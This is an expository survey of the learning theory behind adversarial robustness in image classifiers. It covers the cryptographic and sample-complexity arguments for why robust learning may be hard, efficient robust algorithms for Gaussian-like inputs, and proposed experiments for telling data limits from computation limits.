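The inputs in the constructed tasks are codewords, generator outputs and Gaussian data with secret directions, none of which resemble photographs. Bubeck and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the most important question for their thesis was whether someone could prove a similar result for natural distributions. They expected this to be very difficult, because a proof requires an exact description of the inputs and researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images looks like.

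Degwekar and colleagues doubt that such tasks occur in nature. They had used one-way functions to build tasks where robust learning is hard, and they then proved the converse, that any such task yields a one-way function. They would therefore be very surprised if classifying images gave rise to cryptography. They suggest that if a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient method can find it, and researchers just haven't discovered the method yet.

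### From a hard task to a one-way function

The theorem concerns a task with two classes, say cats and dogs, and makes two assumptions:

1. A robust classifier exists. In each class, it is right on at least 90 per cent of examples under every change within the limit.
2. A single efficient attack works against every learner. After this attack, no efficiently learned classifier is right on more than 60 per cent of examples.

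Running the attack on every example produces two distributions, attacked cats and attacked dogs. The robust classifier answers "dog" for at least 90 per cent of the attacked dogs and at most 10 per cent of the attacked cats. The distributions are therefore far apart statistically, with a total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event) of at least 0.8. But efficient algorithms can barely distinguish them, because an efficient algorithm that is right at most 60 per cent of the time can answer "dog" at most 20 percentage points more often for attacked dogs than for attacked cats.

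Degwekar and colleagues then apply the standard result that one-way functions exist if efficient programs can generate two distributions with these properties. The one-way function is essentially the generating program. Its input is a string of random choices. These determine the task (including any secret key), a set of labelled examples, a class b and one attacked example from that class. The function outputs the labelled examples and the attacked one, but not b or the key.

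This program is easy to run forwards. Suppose an efficient algorithm could also run it backwards, by picking at random among all the inputs that produce a given output. With enough labelled examples to determine a robust classifier, it would usually recover the right b, because attacked examples of the two classes overlap so little. For two equally likely distributions at distance δ, such a guess is right with probability at least (1 + δ²)/2, which is 0.82 when δ = 0.8. That would exceed the 60 per cent limit, so no efficient algorithm can run the program backwards in this way. A further standard step turns the program into a one-way function in the usual sense.

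Under extra conditions, the task can also be used to build a form of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. To send the bit b, the sender generates a new example of class b and attacks it, and the recipient decrypts it with the robust classifier. This requires a way to generate new examples and a way to create the task together with its robust classifier. Degwekar and colleagues point out that the second condition may fail for natural tasks. For photographs, the known robust classifier is human vision, so an attacked picture of a cat or a dog would be a message that any person could read but no efficient program could. CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors, relied on a similar gap between people and programs until programs learned to solve them.

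### Testing the optimistic view

The theorem supports only the claim that hard robust learning would produce cryptography. The optimistic conclusion that robust learning on images is not hard also depends on the claim that image classification does not produce cryptography.

The second step is a judgement about plausibility. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, so finding one in image classification would be consistent with that belief. It would still be surprising, because cryptographic functions usually come from careful design and photographs do not. There is some reason to doubt this intuition. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) argues that random compressing projections, which are common in machine learning, carry the hardness of lattice problems. However, its result concerns large input changes that barely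 change the output.

The first step also applies narrowly, because the theorem requires one attack that works against all learners, whereas the usual attacks on image networks, such as projected gradient descent, target one particular network. Since the theorem's attack is fixed, a learner can run it on its own training examples and train on the results. The theorem assumes that even this fails, meaning that ordinary learning is hard on the attacked data.

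Degwekar and colleagues considered a weaker definition that fits this practice better, in which the attacker may query the classifier before choosing a change. They don't know whether hardness in this sense implies one-way functions. They show that for every time limit T, a single attack fools all classifiers that run within T, though the attack may take polynomially longer than T. This isn't enough for cryptography, because a one-way function must resist algorithms that run for much longer than it takes to compute. The most serious gap in the optimistic argument is therefore that robust learning on images could be intractable against ordinary attacks without the theorem yielding any cryptography.

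Real networks under attack also differ from learners in the constructed tasks by doing much better than chance. The adversarially trained networks of Yang and colleagues classified roughly half of the attacked CIFAR-10 test images correctly, whereas guessing would give 10 per cent. Image classification is therefore not as hard as the constructed tasks.

The theorem could still apply to images even though learners have partial success on them. Degwekar and colleagues note that its constants are fairly arbitrary, and if a robust classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, any limit on learners below 82 per cent would be enough. Suppose half the examples in a two-class task were easy to classify robustly and the other half hid a cryptographic problem. Learners could reach 75 per cent robust accuracy, well above chance, and the task would still yield a one-way function.

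The theorem also describes what happens as inputs grow, and it is not obvious how to apply this to photographs. In the constructed tasks, a longer input comes with a longer secret key, which makes the search harder, but a larger photograph of a cat just shows the same cat in more detail. The constructed tasks also come in families, with a key drawn at random for each one, whereas telling cats from dogs is a single task. If a robust network for that task exists, a short program that prints its weights would "learn" the task instantly. Nobody knows which weights to print, and polynomial running time doesn't measure that difficulty.

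An algorithm can also be efficient in the theoretical sense but too slow to use. For CIFAR-10 images, where n = 3,072, a method that takes n¹⁰ steps would need about 7 × 10³⁴ of them. If that were the fastest way to learn a robust classifier, computation would be the obstacle in practice, even though the task could not be used to build cryptography.

Learning problems may be hard even when they involve no cryptography. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) recalls an old complaint that cryptographic assumptions give results "stronger than necessary", because they make learning hard for typical target functions and not just for the worst ones. The paper instead derives hardness from NP-hardness, for learners limited to few examples. These are worst-case results about ordinary learning, so they don't show that images are hard to learn from. But they weaken the argument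 that natural data is easy to learn from because it involves no cryptography, particularly when the number of photographs is limited.

### Transferable attacks

Images that someone has altered to fool one network often fool others too. Researchers call this transfer, and it might look like the universal attack that Degwekar and colleagues' theorem requires. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that a strict form of transfer does imply a cryptographic object. In their setting, an attacker sends inputs to a defender. The attack counts as transferable if

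- the available resources are enough to learn a classifier with error at most ε on ordinary data,
- every defender within a resource limit misclassifies more than 2ε of the attacker's inputs, and
- no defender within the limit can reliably tell these inputs from ordinary data.

Any task with such an attack gives two distributions, the ordinary inputs and the attacker's, that are statistically far apart but hard to distinguish, as in the proof by Degwekar and colleagues. A classifier with error ε on the ordinary inputs has error at least 2ε on the attacker's, so anyone who knew the true labels could tell large batches of the two apart, but a defender without the labels cannot.

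Głuch and colleagues add that this would normally lead to pseudorandom generators, but it is unclear whether it does here, because producing the distributions requires data from the learning task. Applying Degwekar and colleagues' theorem to photographs raises the same difficulty, because photographs come from cameras and not from a known program. An image generator could replace the camera, but the resulting one-way function would then depend on the generator's pictures being hard to classify robustly.

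Transfer in the usual sense is a much weaker property. An attacker changes a particular image within a limit until it fools one network, then tries the result on another. The attack doesn't have to work on every network that anyone could train, or produce images that a detector can't tell from ordinary data. Głuch and colleagues' definition also has no original image and no limit on the size of a change. If ε is 1 per cent, an attack only has to push the error rate just above 2 per cent. Głuch and colleagues call their use of the term slightly nonstandard. Transfer of attacks between image networks is therefore no evidence that image classification contains a cryptographic problem.

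Their example of a task with a transferable attack shows how much the definition depends on concealment. The inputs are points on a circle, and a secret line through the centre divides them into two classes. Half of the examples appear openly, and half are encrypted in a way that allows computation without decryption. The attacker learns the approximate position of the line, picks a point close to it and encrypts that point. The defender is most likely to misclassify points close to the line, but it can't tell that the encrypted point is one of them. With ε at 1 per cent, the defender might misclassify as few as 0.1 per cent of ordinary points but about 5 per cent of the attacker's inputs, even if it has far more computing power than the attacker.

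Głuch and colleagues also prove that some tasks never permit such an attack. If the true labelling comes from a class of functions with a bounded VC dimension (the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way), a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power. However, the defender may flag suspicious inputs instead of classifying them, so the result does not guarantee a robust classifier.

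### The analogy with ordinary learning

Theorists proved that ordinary learning can be hard long before they studied adversarial examples. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant constructed a task in which a learner has to predict a pseudorandom function on random strings. Degwekar and colleagues built their main task by adding an error-correcting code and a label bit to this one.

Some hardness results also apply to neural networks specifically. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a theorem by Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov about intersections of halfspaces. A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and an intersection contains the points that lie in all of the chosen halfspaces. A network with a single hidden layer can compute whether a point is in the intersection, using one hidden unit to check each halfspace and an output unit to check that the point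 is in all of them. Assuming certain lattice problems are hard, for any constant c > 0, no efficient algorithm can learn intersections of n^c halfspaces in n dimensions, even if it is allowed to output another kind of classifier. With n = 10,000 and c = 1/4, the network would have only ten hidden units.

Klivans and Sherstov's proof uses a public-key encryption scheme whose decryption function is an intersection of n^c halfspaces. An attacker can encrypt as many messages as they like, creating labelled examples with the encrypted text as the input and the message as the label. An algorithm that could learn the decryption function from these examples could decrypt new messages and so break the encryption.

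Much larger networks still learned to classify photographs. Zhao explains that the hard inputs are encrypted random messages, not natural images or language, and that practical success may depend on structure these messages lack, such as smoothness or a small number of underlying features. The standard definition of learnability is also much stricter than practice requires. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that the learner must succeed for every possible distribution of inputs, so a single artificial distribution is enough to prove hardness. The difficulty can also come from the labels rather than from unusual inputs, as in Kearns and Valiant's task, where the strings are uniformly random.

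The constructed tasks for robust learning rely on the same ingredients, so they may be equally poor guides to photographs. This analogy is a good reason not to infer that robust learning on images is hard merely because some tasks are hard, but it is much weaker evidence that it is easy. People dismissed the hardness results for ordinary learning as irrelevant to images because networks had visibly succeeded there, whereas robust learning has had no comparable success after a decade of work.

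An ordinary classifier is tested on inputs from the same source as its training data, so it can rely on whatever structure makes natural images easy to classify. An attacker may move an image to where that structure no longer helps the network. Attacked images stay close to natural ones, and people can still recognise them under the usual limits on the size of the change, so the information needed to classify them is still there. But success on natural images alone doesn't show that an efficient learner can find a classifier that uses this information.

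### Efficient robust learning on well-behaved inputs

A more direct approach is to assume a simple distribution of inputs and look for an algorithm. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, did this for inputs in d dimensions. They assumed that the logarithm of the density is concave, which gives the distribution a single peak, that the inputs have mean zero and the same variance in every direction, and that extreme values are about as rare as in a Gaussian distribution. The labels may be noisy, and the learner has to do nearly as well as the best halfspace.

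They measure fragility by the boundary volume, the probability that an input lies within distance r of a point that the classifier labels differently. For a halfspace, this is at most a constant times r. Their algorithm finds a classifier whose error exceeds that of the best halfspace by about ε and whose boundary volume is at most a constant times r + ε. Its running time and number of examples are d^Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

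The standard method for this problem, polynomial regression, takes about as long but can produce a fragile classifier. It fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies inputs by whether the polynomial is above a threshold. Lange and Vasilyan give the example of a classifier that multiplies 1/ε² of the input numbers and outputs the sign of the product. With ε = 0.1, it multiplies 100 numbers, and the answer flips if any one of them changes sign. For Gaussian inputs, a change of length 0.01 can flip about 55 per cent of this classifier's answers, compared with less than 1 per cent for a halfspace.

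Lange and Vasilyan avoid this in three stages. They first fit the polynomial under constraints that keep random noise from changing its output too often. They then divide the space into four parts and choose a separate threshold for each, so that the classifier is accurate and stable under random noise. Finally, they correct isolated mistakes by comparing each input with random points nearby and changing its label if too many of them have a different one. This last stage is essentially randomized smoothing, which practitioners also use to certify image networks.

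The running time is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but the exponent is very large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is 100 for ε = 0.1, which means about 10³⁴⁹ steps with 3,072 inputs. Robust learning takes about as long as ordinary learning in this setting, which is what matters for the hardness hypothesis. The running time matches that of the best known non-robust algorithm and a lower bound for statistical query algorithms that applies even without robustness.

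*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) extended the result from halfspaces to every function that is robust in the same sense, for Gaussian inputs. It covers all functions whose boundary volume is at most K·r for every r. The algorithm competes with the best of these functions and returns a classifier whose own boundary volume is at most a constant times K·r. The algorithm runs in time d^Õ(K²/ε⁴), or d^Õ(K²/ε²) if K·r is no larger than about ε. The faster running time again matches the statistical query lower bound for ordinary learning, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

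| Class of functions | K, up to a constant | Time for robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Balls | 1 | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | √(log m) | d^Õ(log m/ε⁴) |
| Any combination of m halfspaces | m | d^Õ(m²/ε⁴) |
| Convex sets | d^(1/4) | d^Õ(√d/ε⁴) |

The table includes intersections of d^c halfspaces. Klivans and Sherstov proved that no efficient algorithm can learn this class when the inputs are encrypted messages, even without requiring robustness. Lange and colleagues learn it robustly in quasi-polynomial time, for any fixed ε, when the inputs are Gaussian.

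Their method is a provable relative of adversarial training. One would like to find a polynomial that fits the labels and varies little within distance r of a typical input, but computing how much a polynomial varies within a ball is NP-hard in the worst case. Lange and colleagues therefore add a coordinate a that stands for distance, and look for a polynomial Q(x, a) that satisfies

‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

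Moving x a short distance therefore can't raise Q by more than raising a by the same amount would. If we start at (x, r), move x by a vector z no longer than r, and lower a by the length of z, Q does not rise, because lowering a takes away at least as much as moving x can add. Lowering a the rest of the way to zero can't raise Q either. Therefore Q(x + z, 0) ≤ Q(x, r), and by the same reasoning Q(x + z, 0) ≥ Q(x, −r). The difference between Q(x, r) and Q(x, −r) thus limits how much the output can vary within distance r of x, and the algorithm can keep this difference small without searching for attacks. The algorithm enforces the condition only approximately and on average, so it then smooths the polynomial to make up for the violations.

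These algorithms show that robustness doesn't always make learning harder, but they rely on the input distribution having no gaps, and photographs seem to have gaps. A Gaussian distribution, like other log-concave distributions, has none, so some inputs always lie near the boundary between the classes. Even for a halfspace through the centre of a Gaussian, 38 per cent of inputs are within 0.5 of the boundary. A function can have a small boundary volume only if its boundary is fairly simple, and simple boundaries are easier to learn.

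If the inputs leave gaps between the classes, a boundary through those gaps can be very complicated without coming close to any input. In Bubeck and colleagues' task with secret directions, the inputs avoid the region between the classes, so a robust classifier exists, but it is still hard to find. Photographs resemble this task in one respect, since Yang and colleagues found that images with different labels are well separated. The existence of a robust classifier for photographs therefore doesn't imply that a simple one exists, although it does for Gaussian inputs. This separation doesn't make a robust classifier for photographs hard to find.

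Lange and colleagues also discuss a recent method that makes no assumption about the data distribution. It takes a classifier claimed to have a small boundary volume and either rejects it or returns a similar classifier that is robust. But the guaranteed radius shrinks by a factor of about the square root of the input dimension, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, and the method needs an already trained classifier to start from. They write that robustness for large modern systems remains far from reach.

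Some recent hardness proofs use well-behaved inputs but concern a different kind of adversary. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) studies Gaussian inputs and halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, with an adversary who corrupts some of the training labels. Learning is hard in this setting even though the inputs and target functions are about as simple as possible. But the adversary doesn't perturb the inputs, so the result doesn't separate robust learning from ordinary learning. No proof from 2025 or 2026 appears to establish that separation for photographs or a realistic model of them, so Bubeck and colleagues' question remains open.

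## Proofs that robust learning can need more data

Networks might also be vulnerable because they are trained on too little data. Theorists have constructed tasks where a robust classifier exists and very few examples are enough for ordinary accuracy, but every learner needs many more examples for robustness. These proofs require no cryptographic assumption, because they hold even for learners with unlimited computing time.

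### Two Gaussian clouds

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need more data even for a very simple task. A hidden vector θ with d coordinates and Euclidean norm √d is the centre of class +1, and −θ is the centre of class −1. Each input is the centre of its class plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. They let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), so when d is large, the class is hard to predict from a single coordinate but can be predicted reliably from all of them together.

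A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label (+1 or −1) and averages the results to get an estimate w of θ. It then classifies a new input x by the sign of w·x.

Suppose that d = 3,072 (the size of a CIFAR-10 image), every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 5. After one training example, each weight in w is the correct value plus an error with a standard deviation of 5. These errors mostly cancel when the classifier adds up 3,072 coordinates. For new inputs of class +1, the score w·x averages about 3,072, with a standard deviation of about σ√(d(1 + σ²)) = 1,413. The score has the wrong sign only if it falls more than about 2.2 standard deviations below its average, so the classifier is right about 98.5 per cent of the time.

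An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε can lower the score by ε times the total size of the weights, as in the panda example. After one training example, the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.1. With ε = 1/2, the attacker can lower the score by about 6,250, twice the average score, so robust accuracy is about 1 per cent. Averaging 16 examples reduces the error in each weight to 1.25 and the average size of a weight to 1.3. The attacker can then lower the score by about 2,000, so robust accuracy rises to about 99 per cent.

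The error in each weight after n examples is σ/√n. The attack stops working once ε·σ/√n is small compared with 1, so robust learning requires around ε²σ² examples. That number grows in proportion to √d because σ² does, while one example remains enough for ordinary accuracy at any d.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learner can do much better. They draw θ at random from a standard Gaussian distribution. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is

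μ = n/(σ² + n) × (the average of the training inputs times their labels).

Given the training data, new inputs of class +1 follow a Gaussian distribution centred at μ, and those of class −1 follow a Gaussian with the same spread centred at −μ. If no coordinate of μ is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract μ from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. The two classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier is wrong half the time on average.

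A typical coordinate of μ has size √(n/(σ² + n)), and with probability at least 1 − 1/d the largest is no more than √(8 log d) times that. The attack therefore works whenever

n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 log d),

which is of order ε²√d / log d. The attacker doesn't need to know which classifier the learner chose, and the same change works on every input of a class.

For CIFAR-10's dimension, d = 3,072, √d is about 55, but this describes how the required number of examples grows with dimension, not the number required. With σ = 5 and ε = 1/2, the lower bound at this dimension is only 0.1 examples, so it rules nothing out. If σ keeps growing as d^(1/4), the bound reaches one example at about a million dimensions. The difference between 1 and 16 examples at d = 3,072 is therefore established only for the averaging learner, and the theorem does not rule out a better learner at that size.

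In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues adjusted the model so that ordinary learning needs n₀ examples instead of one. Robust learning then needs about ε²√(d/n₀) times as many, ignoring constants and logarithms. With d = 3,072 and ε close to 1/2, this factor is above 1 only if n₀ is less than about 190. The gap is therefore large only when ordinary learning needs very few examples relative to the dimension. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) proves a similar gap for a more general family of Gaussian models.

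### A similar task without the gap

Schmidt and colleagues' second model, the Bernoulli model, shows how much the result depends on the kind of data. Every coordinate of an input is either 1 or −1. The two classes have opposite prototypes, and each coordinate of an input agrees with the prototype of its class with probability 1/2 + τ, independently of the others.

With d = 3,072 and τ = 0.1, each coordinate of an input agrees with the prototype 60 per cent of the time. Two inputs of the same class agree in about 52 per cent of their coordinates, or 1,597 on average, and inputs of different classes agree in about 48 per cent. A learner with one training example can classify a new input by checking whether the two agree in more than half of their coordinates. This is right almost 99 per cent of the time, much as in the Gaussian model.

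In this task, even a linear classifier that uses the exact prototype has an average lead of only 0.2 per coordinate (0.6 minus 0.4), so an attacker who may change every coordinate by 0.3 can reverse nearly all its answers. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no linear classifier is robust when the attacker may change each coordinate by more than 3τ. When the limit is around τ, learning a robust linear classifier takes about √d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

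A simple nonlinear step removes the problem. The classifier first replaces every positive coordinate with 1 and every negative coordinate with −1. A change smaller than 1 can't alter a coordinate's sign, so this step restores the original input exactly. One training example is then enough for about 99 per cent robust accuracy at any perturbation limit below 1.

The handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black and white, so they resemble this model. When Schmidt and colleagues built a similar thresholding step into the first layer of a network, it needed significantly fewer MNIST images to become robust. The original network could have learned the same step, so building it in only reduced the set of functions that the network could represent. This suggests that knowledge about the data can replace some of the examples. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take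 many intermediate values.

### Unlabelled examples

In the Gaussian model, the extra examples do not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, start from a general observation. A classifier gets an attacked input wrong only if it was already wrong on the original or the attack changed its answer. Therefore

robust error ≤ ordinary error + share of inputs where some allowed change alters the answer.

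A learner needs labels to estimate the ordinary error, but it can estimate how often its answers change from unlabelled inputs alone.

Carmon and colleagues use self-training. The learner first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples, then uses it to guess labels for the unlabelled inputs, and averages those inputs as if the guesses were correct. In the example with σ = 5, a classifier trained on one labelled input guesses about 98.5 per cent of labels correctly, so 16 unlabelled inputs are nearly as useful as 16 labelled ones. The method can work even with much worse guesses. Wrong labels shrink the part of the average that points along θ, but the noise still cancels as the number of inputs grows.

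Carmon and colleagues prove that self-training needs only a constant factor more inputs than learning with labels, although the constants in their two theorems differ by a factor of 72. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) gives a similar proof. Zhai and colleagues instead find the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most, which is close to the line through the two centres. One labelled input then shows which end belongs to which class. Their proof uses a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to d rather than √d.

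Carmon and colleagues' analysis shows that self-training needs 1/α times as many relevant unlabelled inputs if only a share α of the unlabelled inputs belongs to the task and the rest is noise. If half of the inputs are noise, the learner needs twice as many relevant inputs and four times as many inputs in total.

These results make a data limit easier to overcome, since unlabelled images take much less work to collect than labelled ones. The limit remains, because the learner still needs the additional inputs.

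### A random labelling of the hypercube

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a task with a much larger gap. The first d − 1 coordinates of an input are each 1 or −1, chosen at random, so they form a corner of a hypercube. The designer tosses a coin to assign each corner a label φ, also 1 or −1, and keeps the list of labels secret. The last coordinate is δ·φ, where δ is a tiny number, so it is a label-revealing coordinate like the ones in the cryptographic tasks.

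The proof has three steps:

1. A robust classifier exists. It rounds each of the first d − 1 coordinates to 1 or −1 and looks up the corner's label in the secret list. No change smaller than 1 affects the rounding, so its robust accuracy is 100 per cent.
2. Ordinary learning is trivial. The sign of the last coordinate is always the label, so a linear classifier that uses only this coordinate makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs.
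3. Robust learning requires the learner to have encountered most of the corners. An attacker who may change the input by δ sets the last coordinate to 0. If the corner appeared in the training data, the learner can remember its label. If it did not, the training data contain no information about its label, and any guess is right half the time on average.

The training data contain at most n of the 2^(d−1) corners, so average robust accuracy is at most 1/2 + n/2^d. Prach and Lampert round log₂ n up to a whole number and add 7 to get d, which keeps this bound below 51 per cent for any n.

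For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, log₂ n is 15.6, so d = 16 + 7 = 23. The first 22 coordinates give 4,194,304 corners, and 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2 per cent of them. The learner is right on those and on half of the others, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, its training set would have to cover 80 per cent of the corners, which takes about 6.8 million random examples. With 3,072 coordinates, there would be about 10⁹²⁴ corners.

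The number of examples therefore grows exponentially with the dimension, whereas in the Gaussian model it grows as √d. Removing the labels from the training data would make no difference, because the last coordinate reveals them.

Prach and Lampert also show that the amount of data needed grows at most exponentially with the input dimension d. If every input coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ changes of δ, then inputs of different classes are at least 2δ apart. The input space can be divided into ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes with sides no longer than δ. With 37 times as many training examples as boxes, on average at least 99 per cent of new inputs will fall into a box that contains a training example. For those inputs, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is robust to changes of up to about δ/2. This guarantee has no practical value for CIFAR-10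 with δ = 8/255, because it requires about 10⁴⁶²⁵ images. They expect real images to show only a milder form of the effect, which they look for in experiments.

### An upper bound from counting classifiers

Bubeck and colleagues argued in 2018 that a shortage of data is unlikely to explain adversarial vulnerability. They proved that if a finite set of candidate classifiers contains a robust one, the number of examples needed to find a robust classifier grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

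The argument is simplest if one of N candidates is perfectly robust. The learner tests every candidate on every training example under all allowed changes, and keeps one that makes no mistakes. A candidate with a robust error above 10 per cent passes each test with probability less than 0.9, and all n tests with probability less than 0.9ⁿ. The chance that any such candidate passes them all is therefore less than N × 0.9ⁿ. If N doubles, the learner needs only about seven more examples to keep this bound the same.

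For example, with N = 2³⁰⁷² candidates, about 20,300 examples reduce the chance of picking a bad one to 1 per cent. CIFAR-10 has more than twice that many training images. But a learner without a shortcut would have to test about 10⁹²⁵ candidates, as in the search for a secret key. This is why Bubeck and colleagues regard computation as the more likely obstacle.

Their full theorem also covers tasks where even the best candidate makes some errors. If its robust error is δ, the learner can reach δ + δ′ with a number of examples of order

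(δ + δ′)/δ′² × log N.

Many families of tasks contain infinitely many distributions, for instance because θ can vary continuously. Bubeck and colleagues extend the theorem to these families by choosing a finite number of representative distributions. Every distribution in the family must be close enough to a representative that moving each input slightly and replacing a small share of the inputs turns one into the other. A robust classifier for the representative then works almost as well for the original distribution, provided the limit on adversarial changes is slightly smaller.

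They apply this to images from generative models, neural networks that turn random noise into images. Suppose that for each class, some setting of a generator's m weights reproduces the distribution of images closely. Rounding every weight to a fine grid gives a finite set of representatives. The grid has to be finer for generators with more layers, since each layer can amplify rounding errors. For ℓ layers with at most d units each, weights between −B and B, and a tolerance of δ, the logarithm of the number of representatives is at most of order

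m·ℓ·log(dB/δ).

The number of examples grows roughly with the size of the generator rather than exponentially with the size of the image. This is evidence that robust learning on photographs does not need exponentially many examples, provided that a generator of moderate size can describe them well enough. Existing datasets may still be too small. For a generator with a million weights and ten layers, with d = 3,072, B = 1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 100 million examples, before constants and the factor for accuracy.

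### Reconciling the results

The upper and lower bounds are consistent because the two constructed tasks have very different numbers of candidates. In the Gaussian task, Bubeck and colleagues count essentially 2^d possible distributions, so about d examples are enough, which is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' requirement of about √d. In the hypercube task, every labelling of the 2^(d−1) corners is a candidate, so there are 2^(2^(d−1)) candidates. The logarithm of that number is still exponential in d, so the upper bound is too.

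| Task | Candidate classifiers | Examples from the counting argument, for 90% robust accuracy | Examples actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, d = 3,072, σ = 5, ε = 1/2 | 2³⁰⁷² | About 20,300 | At most 16 |
| Hypercube, d = 23 | 2^4,194,304 | About 28 million | About 6.8 million |

For the hypercube, the counting argument gives more than six examples per corner, which is enough for a learner to memorise almost the whole list of corners.

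Two papers improve the upper bound by replacing the logarithm of the number of candidates with the VC dimension of the set of candidates. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that if a perfectly robust candidate exists, the number of examples needed for robust learning is at most proportional to the VC dimension. The best earlier bound was exponential in the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same result, as well as an optimal bound for the case where every candidate makes some errors. Both results hold for any rule about which changes an attacker may make.

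Ordinary learning also requires a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension in the worst case. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning when the learner must handle every possible distribution. This answers a question that Schmidt and colleagues had left open, whether on the order of d examples, which are enough to learn a halfspace in d dimensions, are still enough when an attacker can change the test inputs.

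The gaps in the constructed tasks remain, because each is a gap between ordinary and robust learning on the same distribution. In the hypercube task, the VC dimension of the candidates is the number of corners, 4,194,304, so learning the list of labels takes millions of examples even without an attacker. Ordinary learning is easy only because this distribution includes a coordinate that reveals the label. Similarly, one example is enough for ordinary learning in the Gaussian task only because the two clouds are easy to tell apart.

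Montasser's method also shows how robust learning can need little data but a lot of computation. Picking a single candidate that is robust on all the training examples can fail on new inputs, even when the VC dimension is 1. Montasser instead trains many robust classifiers on random samples of the training data and takes a majority vote. For linear classifiers, the number of training runs is roughly proportional to d. But for some sets of candidates with VC dimension D, a learner that relies on such runs needs at least 2^(D+1) − 1 of them, however many examples it has.

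### How many robust classifiers are plausible for images

Whether 50,000 images can be enough therefore depends on how many robust classifiers are plausible for natural images before anyone looks at the training data, and nobody has measured that number. By the counting argument, 50,000 examples are enough for 90 per cent robust accuracy if there are at most about 2⁷⁶⁰⁰ candidates and one of them is perfectly robust. With that many candidates, the right one could be specified in 7,600 bits, slightly less than a kilobyte.

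A neural network has far more possible settings than that. If the candidates are all the settings of a network with ten million 16-bit weights, the argument requires about a billion images. This doesn't prove that CIFAR-10 is too small, because the same calculation applies to ordinary learning, where networks of this size do well after training on 50,000 images. Counting every setting must therefore greatly overestimate the data needed for ordinary accuracy, and it may do so for robust accuracy too.

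The tasks used to prove that a data limit is possible are as contrived as the cryptographic ones. Prach and Lampert's task uses the same kind of label-revealing coordinate, and its random list of labels has the same role as Degwekar and colleagues' pseudorandom function. Replacing the list with the function turns the data limit into a computation limit. Neighbouring corners of the hypercube have unrelated labels, whereas similar photographs usually show similar things. Doubts that photographs contain cryptography should therefore extend to the idea that they contain a list of millions of unrelated labels.

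The Gaussian task is less artificial, but Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons why its lower bound may not hold for real images. First, the noise in real images might be smaller relative to the differences between classes. Second, the bound applies to learners that must succeed for most values of θ, so a learner with suitable prior knowledge about images could need fewer examples. Convolutional networks already have some of this knowledge built in, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that adding more could make them more robust.

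## How an experiment could tell a data limit from a computation limit

The constructed tasks don't show whether a shortage of data, a shortage of computation or a poor training method makes image networks vulnerable. The table lists what each explanation predicts for five practical tests. The predictions in the third column are for a computation limit as severe as the cryptographic ones.

| Test | Data limit | Cryptographic computation limit | Poor training method |
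|---|---|---|---|
| More real images, same computation | Robust accuracy rises | No gain from any feasible number of images | May rise or fall |
| More computation, same images | No gain | No gain at any feasible scale | Little gain from longer runs, more from a better method |
| Synthetic images from a generator trained on the same images | No gain, unless the generator's design adds knowledge | No gain | May rise |
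| Removing fragile features | Ordinary accuracy falls and robust accuracy stays low | Ordinary accuracy falls and robust accuracy stays low | Ordinary training produces a more robust network |
| Gap between robust training and test accuracy | Can be large or small | Can be large or small | Can be large or small |

The first test adds new training images but keeps the number of training steps the same, so the network sees each image less often. If data is the limit, the new images help because they rule out classifiers that fit the old ones. If the limit is cryptographic, the old images already determine the robust classifier, and adding more doesn't make finding it feasible. Finding it would take computation on the scale of testing every 128-bit key.

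The images a generator produces depend only on its training images, its design and random numbers, so they can't add new information about the classes. If training a classifier on them raises its robust accuracy, either the generator's design supplies useful knowledge about images, or the original images contained information that earlier training failed to use. The second case would count against a data limit at that level of accuracy. The test is valid only if the generator was trained only on the original images.

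Removing fragile features can help distinguish a poor training method from a data or computation limit. In the constructed tasks, a learner without the label-revealing coordinate must solve the hard problem, so its ordinary accuracy falls to chance. Photographs might instead contain robust patterns that are easy to learn but that ordinary training neglects in favour of fragile ones. If so, ordinary training on images without the fragile patterns should produce a fairly robust network.

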